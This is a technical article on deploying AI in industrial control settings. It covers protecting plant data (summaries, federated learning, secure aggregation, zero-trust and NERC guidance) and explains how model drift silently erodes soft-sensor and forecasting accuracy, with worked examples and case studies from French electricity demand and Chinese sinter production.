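An operator who buys equipment with built-in AI can't assume that process data stays on site. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that some of these OT devices may need an internet connection to function, and advise operators to ask whether the vendor can do without one. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a plant can block such connections by allowing only explicitly approved traffic between network zones. That is sound advice if the device still works without the connection, which the operator should test before buying.

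Employees can also export data themselves, for example by pasting a list of alarms into a public chatbot. Food Engineering cites a 2025 IBM study in which 20% of respondents reported a data breach involving AI tools that staff used without approval. The study looked at companies generally, so it says little about how often this happens in plants. A language model that runs on site would give engineers an alternative, and a marketing manager for Mitsubishi Electric's GENESIS software expects such products to become available. (He has an interest in selling them.)

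### Sending summaries instead of readings

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend moving only the summaries or features that the model requires. A feature is a quantity that engineers calculate from process data to use as a model's input. For example, a station that measures pressure once a second records 86,400 readings a day. If it sends only the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation for each hour, it sends 96 numbers a day off site.

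Someone who steals the hourly figures still learns the normal pressure range and the daily pattern of demand. But the figures don't show how the pressure behaves in the seconds after a pump starts, which an intruder would need to know to forge a convincing live signal.

The model loses the same detail. For example, the sticking valve makes a temperature swing between 80.0 and 80.3 °C every ten minutes. If the swing is a smooth wave, its standard deviation is about 0.11 °C, and random noise can have the same mean and standard deviation. An engineer who suspects sticking valves could add a count of how often the temperature crosses its average. With one reading a minute, the swing crosses it about 12 times an hour and random noise about 30 times. But somebody has to think of this count, and it can't be calculated for past years if the station has kept only the hourly figures.

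For some models, summaries lose nothing. To fit a straight line that predicts purity $y$ from temperature $x$, each site needs to send only its number of readings and four sums. Head office adds these up across the sites and calculates the slope:

$$b = \frac{n\sum xy - \sum x \sum y}{n\sum x^2 - \left(\sum x\right)^2}$$

This is exactly the slope it would get from the pooled readings. Each sum has to cover many readings, because anyone with the sums for only two readings can work out both temperatures.

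Data is harder to clean once it has been summarised. Suppose a station reports 1,000 pressure readings of 6 bar, but ten of them are in psi and appear as 87. The mean rises to 6.81 and the standard deviation from zero to about 8. Head office would notice a problem but couldn't remove the ten readings from the summary. Each station therefore needs someone who can clean the data before the software summarises it.

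### Federated learning

Few models are as simple as a straight line. For a more complicated one, the sites can use federated learning. Head office sends every site the same starting model. Each site trains it for a while on its own data and returns the changed parameters, $w_k$. Head office then averages them, giving more weight to sites with more readings:

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of readings at site $k$ and $n$ is the total. Head office sends the average back to the sites, and the next round begins.

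This can be less accurate than training on pooled data. Suppose that two plants have equally many readings and want to learn how much purity changes per degree. Plant A has run over a wide range of temperatures, with nine times the variance of plant B's. On its own data, A finds a slope of 2 and B finds 4. If the company pooled the data and allowed each plant its own constant term, A's wider range would count for more:

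$$\frac{9 \times 2 + 1 \times 4}{10} = 2.2$$

If each plant instead trains to completion and head office averages the results, weighted by number of readings, the slope is 3. When B's figure is mostly noise, this average is a worse guide for both plants. Head office can avoid the error by averaging after every small training step, but then the sites have to exchange far more messages.

With a neural network, the accuracy lost to federated learning depends on how much the plants differ and how often they exchange updates, so an operator has to measure it. The operator can train the model with federated learning and again on pooled data, using a few sites whose data the company has already pooled, and compare the errors on the same later months. NSA lists federated learning among its recommended techniques for protecting data and warns that computing costs may limit their use, but gives no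 figure for the lost accuracy.

Federated learning can still leak readings through both its updates and the finished model. The NSA recommends combining federated learning with secure multi-party computation, which lets sites calculate a joint result without revealing what each contributed.

A simple version uses random numbers that cancel out. Suppose three stations have updates of 2, 4 and 3, and each pair of stations agrees on a secret number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. The first two stations choose 50, the first and third choose 20, and the last two choose 70:

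$$\begin{aligned}
2 + 50 - 20 &= 32 \\
4 - 50 + 70 &= 24 \\
3 + 20 - 70 &= -47
\end{aligned}$$

Head office receives 32, 24 and −47, and can't learn anything useful from any one of them, but they add up to 9, the true total. However, head office also can't see which station sent a bad update, so a broken sensor or a deliberate attempt to corrupt the model is harder to trace.

Another option is differential privacy, in which the company adds a measured amount of random noise to limit what anyone can infer about individual records. NSA notes a trade-off between this protection and accuracy. The trade-off is worse for a company with few sites. If each of $k$ sites adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in a simple average is $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, which is $0.58\sigma$ for three sites and $0.1\sigma$ for a hundred.

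Federated learning also conflicts with one-way gateways. If training takes 50 rounds, head office has to send a model to each site 50 times, and a gateway that only lets data out would block every transfer. A company could instead put a training computer in each site's demilitarised zone and send it plant data through the gateway. The readings would then leave the control network but not the site.

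### Controls on a central store

If the company pools its readings, it can still keep the engineering data that explains them out of the central store. The store might hold a series called "4417" while the table that identifies it as the outlet pressure of pump 3 stays at the station. A model can train on the series without the pump's name. A thief could probably guess from the daily pattern that the series relates to water demand, but would still have to match it to a pump and a controller. The company's own analysts would have to ask the station whenever they wanted to interpret a result. Engineers should check what an export contains, because CISA notes that some data historians track engineering data as well as readings.

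Retention limits shorten the time in which pooled data can be stolen. Assume again that a central store has a 5% chance of a breach each year. If the company keeps the pooled data for five years, the chance of at least one breach is about 23%. If it pools the data for three months, trains the model and deletes the copy, the chance is about 1.3%. The station historians still have the originals, so the company can rebuild the training set later if it keeps the cleaning instructions. Deletion has to include backups, and NSA advises overwriting or cryptographically erasing drives before reusing or discarding them.

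Signed records protect training data against tampering, which could alter the model's behaviour. The NSA recommends a ledger in which people can add entries but not change old ones, and each person cryptographically signs the revisions they make. Software can also calculate a file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Neither method detects readings that were wrong when they were recorded, so a thermometer stuck at 60 °C would still produce validly signed records.

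NSA accepts that operators may need to delete old material. One way to reconcile a permanent ledger with a retention limit is to keep only the hashes permanently. Each hash should cover a whole day's file rather than a single reading. A pressure between 0 and 10 bar, recorded to two decimal places, has only 1,001 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matched.

Logs can show who took the data. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to track how much data each device and user sends out, and to give the AI system its own identity in the logs. In Food Engineering, a consultant from the automation company Yokogawa suggests alerting security staff to large transfers. But a thief who copies 50 MB a day from a 10 GB store will have all of it after 200 days, so alerts should also cover running totals. Retraining can cause false alarms, because reading the whole store looks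 like theft. The company could run retraining from a separate account that works only on scheduled days.

For data that goes to a vendor, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a policy that specifies where the vendor stores the data and how it is sent and encrypted. They note that operators may not want vendors to train AI on it. They also want operators to be able to switch off AI features, and warn that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government. The clause on training needs particular care because deleting the data later doesn't remove what the vendor's model has learned. If data is stolen, a contract can give the operator a claim for damages, but the data will no longer be secret.

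### The 2026 zero-trust guides

Under zero trust, being inside a network doesn't entitle anyone to access. The system checks who is making each request and in what circumstances, and the operator plans as though an intruder had already got in. CISA and its co-authors published their guide to applying zero trust in OT on 29 April 2026. They say applying the office version wholesale would be "neither reasonable nor feasible", because old controllers can't support it and a security control that blocks an operator in an emergency is dangerous.

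The most useful addition for AI projects is setting permissions for individual data tags. A maintenance model could be allowed to read a pump's current and vibration, but not to write anything or read the rest of the station's data. CISA also tells operators not to connect the login systems of the office and the plant, so an intruder who steals an analyst's password at head office can't use it to open a station's historian. Operators can give vendors access for a specified maintenance window instead of permanently.

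For data in transit inside the plant, CISA considers signing typically more important than encryption, because encryption can slow a time-critical system. An expired certificate also won't stop operations if the messages are unencrypted. Where encryption is worthwhile, CISA would first protect the addresses and function codes that reveal what a message does, since a constantly changing pressure value is often less sensitive. That reasoning doesn't extend to a ten-year archive of such values. CISA does call for encrypting data that enters or leaves the control network, which would include the feed to an AI system.

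NSA released a guide, *Hardening Department of War Critical Operational Technology Environments with Zero Trust Principles*, on 8 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*. The guide is mainly for people who run national security systems, military networks and defence contractors' networks, though NSA says it also applies to those who protect other infrastructure. NSA's announcement sets no deadline. According to ExecutiveGov, NSA warns that organisations create new openings for attack when they build AI into OT, and that adversaries use AI to automate reconnaissance.

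NIST is also revising its main OT guide. The draft *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), released on 21 September, adds material on cloud services and zero-trust architecture. NIST is taking comments until 30 November, so the details may change.

### Protected grid information in the cloud

These guides are mostly advice, but NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for the power companies they cover. Two of them, CIP-004 and CIP-011, protect information that someone could use to gain unauthorised access to the grid's control systems or to threaten them. This can include a network diagram or a collection of network addresses, but not a single device name without context.

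The versions that took effect in January 2024 made it easier to use cloud storage while following the rules. They focus on who has access to the information, and a person has access only if they can both obtain and use it. A cloud company employee who can copy an encrypted file but has no key therefore doesn't have access.

Encryption helps with backups more than with AI, because a model normally needs decrypted data to make a prediction. A vendor that runs the model in its own cloud may therefore need the key, and the power company would then have to authorise the vendor's staff who could use it. A year of transformer temperatures on its own would probably fall outside the definition of protected information. The same export could fall within that definition if it included the relays' network addresses, which is another reason to keep engineering data separate.

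### When is pooling worth the risk?

Pooled data can make a model better, but only if the sites are similar enough. Suppose each of $k$ sites estimates some quantity from its own data, with an error variance of $v$, and the true values differ between sites with a variance of $\tau^2$. If every site uses the average of all the estimates, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{v}{k} + \tau^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

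This is smaller than $v$, the error from using only the site's own data, exactly when $\tau^2$ is smaller than $v$.

Take three stations that each want to estimate the average life of a pump bearing. Individual lives vary with a standard deviation of two years, and the stations' true averages vary with a standard deviation of half a year, so $\tau^2 = 0.25$. With ten failures per station, $v$ is 0.4, and pooling reduces the squared error to 0.3. With 100 failures per station, $v$ is 0.04, and pooling raises the error to 0.18. (A statistician could do better than either by giving a station's own data more weight as it accumulates.)

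The case for pooling data is strongest for rare events such as equipment failures, and weakest for a soft sensor at a plant whose laboratory produces over 1,000 results a year. The company could pool only the repair records and a few features from the weeks before each failure, which would expose much less than continuously copying every reading.

Pooling helps with cleaning data and recognizing drift in a different way, by letting analysts compare stations. An analyst who can see all three stations will notice that one station's pressures are 14.5 times as high as the others', and can guess that it uses psi. If a model's errors grow at only one station, the cause is probably local, such as a replaced meter. If they grow at every station, a change in the weather or a software update is more likely. To compare errors, each station can send the model's average error for the day instead of its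 readings, and engineers can examine the raw data at the station where the error has changed.

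## Why does a model lose accuracy without anyone noticing?

A trained model is usually a fixed formula that describes the plant as it was when engineers collected the training data, so it loses accuracy as the plant changes. Operators often miss this model drift because the true values needed to check the predictions arrive late or never, and because the plant's own controls can keep the display looking normal.

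### Data drift and concept drift

Let $x$ stand for the readings that a model receives and $y$ for the quantity it predicts. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$$

Data drift is a change in $P(x)$, which describes how often each reading occurs. Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, which describes which values of $y$ go with a given reading. Researchers also call these virtual and real drift (*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, 2023), and some use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution.

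Data drift does not always make a model less accurate. For example, a soft sensor might estimate an impurity $y$, in parts per million (ppm), from the feed rate $x$, in tonnes an hour. Its training data covered feed rates from 20 to 25, where the formula $y = 2x + 5$ fitted well. If a busy month moves the usual rate from 21 to 24, the distribution of feed rates, $P(x)$, has changed, but the estimates are as good as before. If the plant starts running at 30, where the impurity has always risen more steeply, the model estimates 65 ppm when the true value is 70. The relationship between feed rate and impurity has not changed, but the training data included no examples from that range.

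Concept drift makes a model wrong on readings that its training data covered thoroughly. CISA and its partners mainly describe drift as data unlike the training data. That description fits the plant running at 30 tonnes an hour better than it fits concept drift.

Whether an event counts as data drift or concept drift depends partly on what the plant measures. Suppose that the impurity also depends on a contaminant $c$ in the feed, so that $y = 2x + 5 + c$, and that nobody measures $c$. The model can then learn only an average over the contaminant levels in its training data:

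$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c \mid x)$$

If a new supplier's material raises $c$ from 0 to 3, the chemistry stays the same and only the distribution of $c$ changes, but the relation between $x$ and $y$ shifts by 3 ppm, which is concept drift. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, call drift latent when it starts in a variable the model doesn't receive. If the plant had an analyser for $c$ and a model trained on feeds with varying levels of $c$, the same delivery would cause data drift instead, and the estimate would still be correct.

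The two kinds of drift often occur together. *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model* (Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 660 MW power plant where models trained on January data failed in April. The distributions of the readings had shifted between the two months. The correlations between the readings had also changed, which the paper treats as concept drift. Changed correlations are weak evidence of concept drift, because a correlation also depends on $P(x)$. If $y = 2x + 5$ plus random scatter with a standard deviation of 1, and the standard deviation of $x$ falls from 1 to 0.25, the correlation halves from 0.89 to 0.45 even though the relation between $x$ and $y$ stays the same.

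### What changes in a plant

*Performance-Based Plant-Model-Mismatch Detection in Soft-Sensor Control Loops* (Zhai and Shardt) attributes the decline of soft sensors to changes in raw materials, catalyst activity, the surroundings and operating conditions. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adds sensor drift, maintenance and changes in control policy. Most of these causes can alter both factors, depending on which instruments the plant has.

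| Change in the plant | What it usually alters | Usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| New feedstock | $P(y \mid x)$, if no instrument measures the difference | Sudden, or gradual if the plant blends it in |
| Worn or fouled equipment | $P(y \mid x)$, and $P(x)$ if operators compensate | Gradual |
| Maintenance | Both | Sudden |
| Ageing sensor | Both, or only $P(y \mid x)$ if a controller holds the reading at a set point | Gradual |
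| Recalibrated sensor | Both | Sudden |
| Seasons | $P(x)$, and $P(y \mid x)$ if the model lacks the outdoor or cooling-water temperature | Recurring |
| New product grade | $P(x)$, and $P(y \mid x)$ if the recipe differs in ways the model has no reading for | Sudden, often recurring |
| Changed control settings | $P(x)$, and how readings follow one another in time | Sudden |

The problem in the last row can affect even a model that is correct whenever the plant is steady. If engineers retune a controller so that a temperature settles in five minutes instead of 20, a soft sensor that relies on the old delay will be wrong during every change.

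The slower a change is, the harder it is to notice. Suppose fouling in a heat exchanger pushes the true impurity above the estimate by another 0.05 ppm each day. A plant that aims for 50 ppm will reach its limit of 52 ppm after 40 days. At three samples a day, the laboratory will report 120 results in that time, each on average less than 0.02 ppm further from the estimate than the one before. Nobody has a reason to raise an alarm about the fouling itself either. *BALLAST* (2026), a simulation study of industrial control systems, points out that maintenance guidance treats the gradual loss of pump efficiency as a normal operating condition, not a fault.

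"Gradual" drift has two meanings in this literature. *A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning* (2022) calls a steady change such as fouling "incremental", and uses "gradual" for a period in which the old and new conditions both occur until the new one takes over. Drift is gradual in this second sense when a plant moves to a new supplier over time and receives deliveries from both in the meantime. Its model will be right on some days and wrong on others, which engineers can easily mistake for noise.

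Recurring change brings back earlier conditions. Cleaning the heat exchanger returns it to roughly its original state, so a model retrained on data from the fouled exchanger immediately becomes wrong. Seasons recur more predictably. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) uses the word "drift" only for changes that nobody could foresee, and treats hot summers as part of what a model should have learned. That is reasonable if the training data cover at least a full year, but a model trained only on data from October to March has no examples of July conditions.

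### The soft sensor after a change of feedstock

More feed means more product, so the plant wants to run as close to the impurity limit of 52 ppm as it safely can. A controller adjusts the feed rate to hold the soft sensor's estimate at a target of 50:

$$2x + 5 = 50 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 22.5$$

With the old feedstock the true impurity is also 50. Then the new feedstock arrives, and the true relation becomes $y = 2x + 8$. The soft sensor still calculates $2x + 5$, so the controller receives an estimate of 50 and leaves the feed rate alone. The true impurity is now

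$$2 \times 22.5 + 8 = 53$$

which is over the limit. The screen shows 50 throughout.

The laboratory takes a sample every 8 hours and needs 4 hours to analyse it. The first result for the new feedstock therefore comes 4 hours after the change if the feedstock arrives just before a sample, but 12 hours after if it arrives just after one. In 12 hours, the plant turns 270 tonnes of feed into product that may be unsaleable, and the soft sensor, at one estimate a minute, produces 720 estimates that are all 3 ppm too low.

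The formula gives 50 whenever the feed rate is 22.5, whether or not 50 is right. The margin of error that some models report wouldn't help here. A margin based on the errors in training might be 1 ppm, so the screen would show 50 ± 1. A margin that widens for unfamiliar readings would stay narrow, because 22.5 is in the middle of the training range.

An error in the other direction can last even longer, because every sample passes and no customer complains. If the new feedstock had been cleaner, with $y = 2x + 2$, the true impurity would be 47. The plant could have run at 24 tonnes an hour instead of 22.5, so it would be losing about 6% of its possible throughput.

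Somebody at the plant often knows about the change. Zong and colleagues note that engineers record events such as a fall in ore grade or a new reagent formula in shift reports and maintenance logs, but a deployed model usually has no way to use these records. The person who signed for the new reagent may not know that a soft sensor depends on it.

### When the true value comes late or not at all

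The wait for a first laboratory result can be as long as 12 hours, and one result may not persuade anyone. Suppose the laboratory's results scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 2 ppm. Even when the soft sensor is perfectly accurate, about one result in seven or eight, or one every two or three days, will differ from it by 3 ppm or more. A supervisor who cut production each time would mostly be reacting to laboratory error, so it is reasonable to wait for a second sample, which extends the longest delay to 20 hours.

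Engineers can misjudge a model's error by comparing a laboratory result with the wrong estimate. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) explains that they have to use the estimate from the time of sampling, because the process may have changed by the time the result arrives. Suppose the model estimates 50 ppm when somebody takes a sample, and the plant switches to a grade with a target of 60 ppm while the laboratory is analysing the sample. If the result is 53 ppm, an engineer who compares it with the current estimate of 60 ppm will conclude that the model reads 7 ppm too high, when it actually reads 3 ppm too low. King points out in *Practical Process Control Part 22* that laboratory systems often record when a sample was due, not when somebody took it, so even a careful engineer may not have the right time.

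Iron ore sintering, which fuses fine ore into lumps for the blast furnace, combines most of these difficulties. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (Zhao, Yang and Wang, 2026) describes a process in which raw materials, equipment and operating strategy keep changing, while quality is measured in a laboratory. Methods that correct a model from its latest error don't work well there, because the plant has changed by the time that error is known.

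In predictive maintenance, a loss of accuracy can take years to notice because failures are rare. A site with ten pumps that each fail once in five years has about two failures a year. Suppose its model used to predict nine in ten failures and now predicts only half. It still has a one in four chance of predicting the next two, so a full year could pass without a missed failure.

### How feedback control hides the error

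Operators usually notice trouble when a value moves away from its target, but a controller keeps whatever value it receives at the target. According to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a soft sensor that has given reasonable results online is then used as the measuring device in a control loop. The controller then holds the soft sensor's estimate at the target, so if the estimate is wrong, the true value can be off target and operators may not notice.

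The same thing happens with an ordinary instrument. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) analyses the control of a device that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen with an electric current. The measured current is

$$y_m = y + f + \omega$$

where $y$ is the true current, $f$ the sensor fault and $\omega$ random noise. If the controller takes no account of $f$, the measured current settles at the set point and the true current settles at the set point minus $f$. With a set point of 100 amperes and a sensor that reads 5 too high, the screen shows 100 and the device gets 95. In the words of *Physical AI* (2026), a control loop "may regulate the wrong variable with high precision".

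If the control loop had used a fast, accurate impurity analyser, the controller would have responded to the new feedstock by cutting the feed rate from 22.5 to 21 to bring the impurity back to 50, and an operator might have asked why production had dropped. With the soft sensor in the loop, the feed rate stays at 22.5, and tighter control of the estimate leaves operators fewer signs that anything has changed.

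Operators can't always spot a bad model from experience. They may well notice if the product looks different or a pump sounds wrong, but they can't tell from a trend line that the controller keeps flat.

### Averages that hide one operating mode

Even when ground truth is plentiful, people usually look at a summary of it. Suppose that a plant makes grade A for 90% of the time and grade B for the rest, and that the model's average error is 1 ppm on both. A change in the recipe for grade B raises the error on that grade to 4 ppm. The overall average becomes

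$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$$

If the plant investigates only when the average error passes 1.5, it will keep selling badly controlled grade B. *Semi-supervised Approach to Soft Sensor Modeling for Fault Detection in Industrial Systems* (2019) notes that a soft sensor's error can change between operating modes even when the process has no fault. An engineer therefore needs a separate error figure for each mode, and collecting enough samples to calculate one for a rare mode may take months.

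A popular accuracy score makes this worse. $R^2$ compares a model's squared error with the overall variance of the true values. Suppose that a plant spends half its time at 50 ppm and half at 80. The mean is 65 and the variance is 225. If every estimate is 3 ppm too low, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{3^2}{225} = 0.96$$

Most engineers would be pleased with a score of 0.96, but an error of 3 ppm is enough to break the limit in the earlier example. The score is high because the model can tell the two grades apart, which the operators could already do without the model.

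### Why the inputs alone cannot reveal concept drift

Readings arrive every minute, unlike laboratory results, so they are convenient to monitor for drift. Monitoring them can reveal data drift, but not a change in $P(y \mid x)$ if $P(x)$ stays the same.

Any monitor that uses only readings comes down to a rule that raises an alarm for some set $A$ of possible readings and not for others. The probability of an alarm is

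$$P(\text{alarm}) = \sum_{x \in A} P(x)$$

The monitor's calculation doesn't include $y$. If $P(x)$ is the same before and after the change, the monitor raises alarms at the same rate, so its alarms carry no information about the change. A monitor that examines a week of readings at once has the same limit if the pattern over the week also stays the same. Watching the model's estimates doesn't help either, because the model calculates them from $x$. In the feedstock example, the feed rate is 22.5 and the estimate is 50 both before and after the change.

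*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) calls this a mathematical boundary, not an engineering shortcoming. In its tests, pure concept drift produced exactly zero change in every monitoring measure. That result was inevitable, so it is better read as a check on the software than as new evidence.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often concept drift occurs without a change in the input data. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that detectors that work without ground truth rely on the two happening together. In a plant with hundreds of sensors, they often will. For example, a new feedstock that raises the impurity may also boil at a slightly different temperature.

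Barboza and colleagues give a more exact condition. If $y$ has no effect on any of the measured variables, a change in how the process produces $y$ leaves $P(x)$ as it was. If $y$ does affect one of them, $P(x)$ may change too. An impurity that slowly clogs a filter downstream, for instance, would raise the pressure in front of that filter. A monitor that included the pressure reading would have a chance of noticing, even though the soft sensor has no use for it as an input. How good that chance is depends on the size of the effect and on the noise, which each plant has to find out for itself. (Practical detectors come later.)

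### When a model changes its own data

A model can also cause drift itself, because people act on its advice and their actions alter the data it later receives. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for digital twins, which are computer models that stay in step with a physical system. Readings update the twin, its predictions inform decisions, and the decisions change how the system runs. The loop can form without automation, as when a crew follows a printed list of recommended repairs. The full title of *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls the resulting drift "performative".

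Predictive maintenance gives the clearest case. Suppose that before a plant had a model, machines vibrated strongly in 100 machine-months, and 40 of those ended in a failure. A model trained on these records learns that strong vibration means a 40% risk. The plant starts using it, and over the next 100 machine-months with strong vibration the crew replaces the bearing in 95. Of the five machines that nobody repairs, two fail. The new records contain 100 cases of strong vibration and two failures:

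$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{strong vibration}) = 2\%$$

If engineers retrain the model on these records without including the repairs in the data, it learns that strong vibration is nearly harmless, even though the risk to an unrepaired machine is still 40%. The model stops giving warnings, the crew stops replacing bearings, and the failures return.

The model also looks inaccurate when it is working well. Each successful warning leads to a repair that prevents the failure, so a simple score counts the warning as a false alarm. Managers could switch off a good model because of that score.

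Leaving out the repaired machines removes the false 2% but leaves only five cases. Two of those five failed, which is compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The five may also be unusual, for instance if the crew skipped them because they sounded healthy.

*System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020) says that maintenance "censors" later failures, which in statistics means that the record stops before the failure happens. It adds that a repair can change how the equipment wears afterwards, so if a machine fails two years after a repair, engineers learn little about how long it would have lasted without one. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) warns that engineers get biased estimates if they discard censored records or treat them as failures.

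Suppose three of ten bearings fail after 2, 3 and 4 years, and a crew replaces the other seven at 5 years while they still work. If engineers leave the seven out of the data, they get an average life of 3 years. If they count the replacements as failures, they get 4.4 years. Both figures are too low, because the seven would have lasted longer than 5 years.

The second mistake can grow with each new estimate. If a model puts the average bearing life at 4.4 years, the crew may replace every bearing by year 4. No recorded life can then exceed 4 years, so the next estimate is lower and the crew replaces bearings even earlier. The plant sees fewer failures each time, which looks like success, but it also throws away more sound bearings.

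Models in the other uses alter their data too. If a forecast of peak electricity demand leads a grid operator to pay factories to cut their consumption, the peak doesn't happen and the forecast looks too high. Using the soft sensor in the control loop narrows the range of its data, because the controller keeps the feed rate close to 22.5. After a year, the historian may hold over a thousand laboratory results for the impurity near that rate and almost none at 20 or 25.

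## How much accuracy has been lost in measured cases?

Electricity forecasting gives the clearest measurements of lost accuracy, because meters record actual demand soon after each forecast. Evidence from industrial processes is more limited and comes from simulations or from recorded data that researchers replayed through their models.

### French electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

France's first Covid lockdown began on 17 March 2020. Most businesses closed, demand for electricity fell, and the weekday demand pattern began to look like a Saturday's. Forecasting models trained on data from ordinary years kept predicting the usual weekday demand.

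Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) measured how much accuracy forecasting models lost during the lockdown in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. All three worked for EDF, the main French electricity provider. They trained models on national half-hourly demand from January 2012 to August 2019 and tested them on recorded data from three later periods: the six and a half months before the lockdown, its first month, and the seven and a half weeks after that.

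Their basic model is a generalised additive model (GAM), the type that EDF uses as its main forecasting tool. It adds up separate curves for influences such as temperature and time of year, along with terms for the type of day and for demand one day and one week earlier. One of their two scores is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the errors as percentages of actual demand, regardless of whether the forecast was too high or too low. A forecast of 52,000 MW when actual demand is 50,000 MW has an error of 4%.

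| Model | 1 Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April 2020 | 16 April to 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| GAM that updates after each new reading | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same, with the date of the lockdown supplied | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted mix of up to 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

In the first month, the fixed model's typical error (the root mean squared error) rose from 1,085 to 2,961 megawatts, the latter roughly the output of three nuclear reactors. Obst and colleagues report that in live use, errors of around 5% in the first few weeks forced experts to correct the forecasts.

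The fixed model failed even though its inputs included the previous day's demand, which gave it some information about the fall. It had learned the usual changes from one day to the next, such as the rise from Sunday to Monday, and it kept adding that rise after most of it had disappeared. A model that used only the weather and the calendar would probably have done worse.

Models that kept learning recovered much of the loss. For the weighted mix in the first month, the share recovered is

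$$\frac{4.83 - 2.54}{4.83 - 1.39} \approx 67\%$$

and in the later period it is about 94%. A single updating model that had the date of the lockdown recovered 61% and then 87%.

Updating helped least at the start, when there was very little new data to learn from. On 16 and 17 March, the fixed model's typical error was 3,005 MW, compared with 2,674 MW for the updating model with the date. A third version did better, at 1,984 MW, because it used corrections from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and by the later period the Italian corrections had raised the error to 6.09%, about twice that of the uncorrected model.

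These results somewhat overstate how accurate the models would be in real use. The researchers used actual temperatures, whereas a real forecaster has only a weather forecast. The weighted mix also included a forecast that treated every day as a Saturday, an idea that came from seeing how the lockdown had changed demand. Without that forecast, the mix's error in the first month was 3.01%.

Giving the updating model the date of the lockdown cut its first-month error by almost one percentage point. A utility could fairly use that date because the government had announced the lockdown on national television, but a plant gets no such notice when its new feedstock contains slightly more contaminant.

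The size of a loss also depends on how one measures it. The study included an ARIMA model, a classical method that extrapolates from recent demand. When the lockdown began, its percentage error rose by about a third, from 4.10% to 5.44%, but its typical error in megawatts fell slightly, from 3,341 to 3,248, probably because total demand was lower. The fixed GAM's error tripled, but it was still more accurate than the ARIMA model on both measures. An operator who compared the two only by how much their errors had grown would have chosen the less accurate model.

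### Sinter quality at a Chinese steelworks

Zhao and colleagues divided about seven months of production records from one sintering plant into 2,283 samples, each covering one two-hour production cycle. The models predict five laboratory results: the sinter's content of total iron, iron oxide, silica and lime, and its basicity, which is usually the ratio of lime to silica. They trained the models on the first 1,500 cycles and used the other 783, about 65 days of continuous running, to simulate live use.

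The researchers also ran the test on shuffled records, so that the training set contained cycles from the whole seven months. The difference between the two tests is a rough estimate of what a model loses when it has to predict a future it has not seen. The errors are averages over the five quantities:

| Model | MAPE on shuffled data | MAPE in time order | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA-MSDL (the researchers' own, which updates itself) | 1.09% | 1.18% | 1.1 |
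| Transformer | 1.65% | 2.25% | 1.4 |
| Ventingformer | 1.25% | 2.79% | 2.2 |
| LSTM | 1.44% | 4.23% | 2.9 |
| GRU-PLS | 1.74% | 4.61% | 2.7 |
| OB-ISSID | 1.31% | 13.57% | 10.4 |

This probably exaggerates the loss, and it is not a before-and-after comparison. The shuffled test gives the model an advantage it would never have in service, because the training set includes cycles from a few hours before or after almost every test cycle, when the plant was burning much the same mix.

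The ranking also changed, with OB-ISSID third of six on shuffled data and last on data in time order. Zhao and colleagues describe it as an online method, so its ability to update did not prevent the loss of accuracy. However, its results varied widely over the 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points, and the developers of the competing method ran the test. The tenfold loss is therefore weak evidence of how well OB-ISSID could perform if its own designers ran it.

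DA-MSDL had an advantage over fixed models because it could learn from laboratory results as they came in. A fairer comparison is with the same neural network without the updates. The two were about equally accurate at first, but the fixed version's error then rose gradually, with sharp spikes around several of the points where the software had detected a change. This is the best evidence in the study that the plant's drift caused the loss of accuracy, since both versions started from the same design. However, the paper's list of test settings doesn't give the laboratory delay, and a short delay would make updating look easier than it is.

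In this case, a model can be useless even if its percentage error is only 1% or 2%. The reported errors imply that the sinter's iron content in the test period was about 56%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. Always guessing the period's average would have given an error of about 0.3%. DA-MSDL's error was 0.32%, and its $R^2$ for iron was −0.26. A negative $R^2$ means that a model did worse than that constant guess. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody would know the period's average in advance. All five of the other models had a negative $R^2$ for every one of the five quantities. DA-MSDL did much better on silica, with an $R^2$ of 0.66.

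The researchers also removed the cycles in which the plant was starting up or shutting down, so the results leave out the times when a model trained on steady production would be least reliable.

### An outdated plant model in a simulation

The French and Chinese studies measure how wrong the predictions became, while the simulation in *BALLAST* measures how an outdated model affects the process that depends on it.

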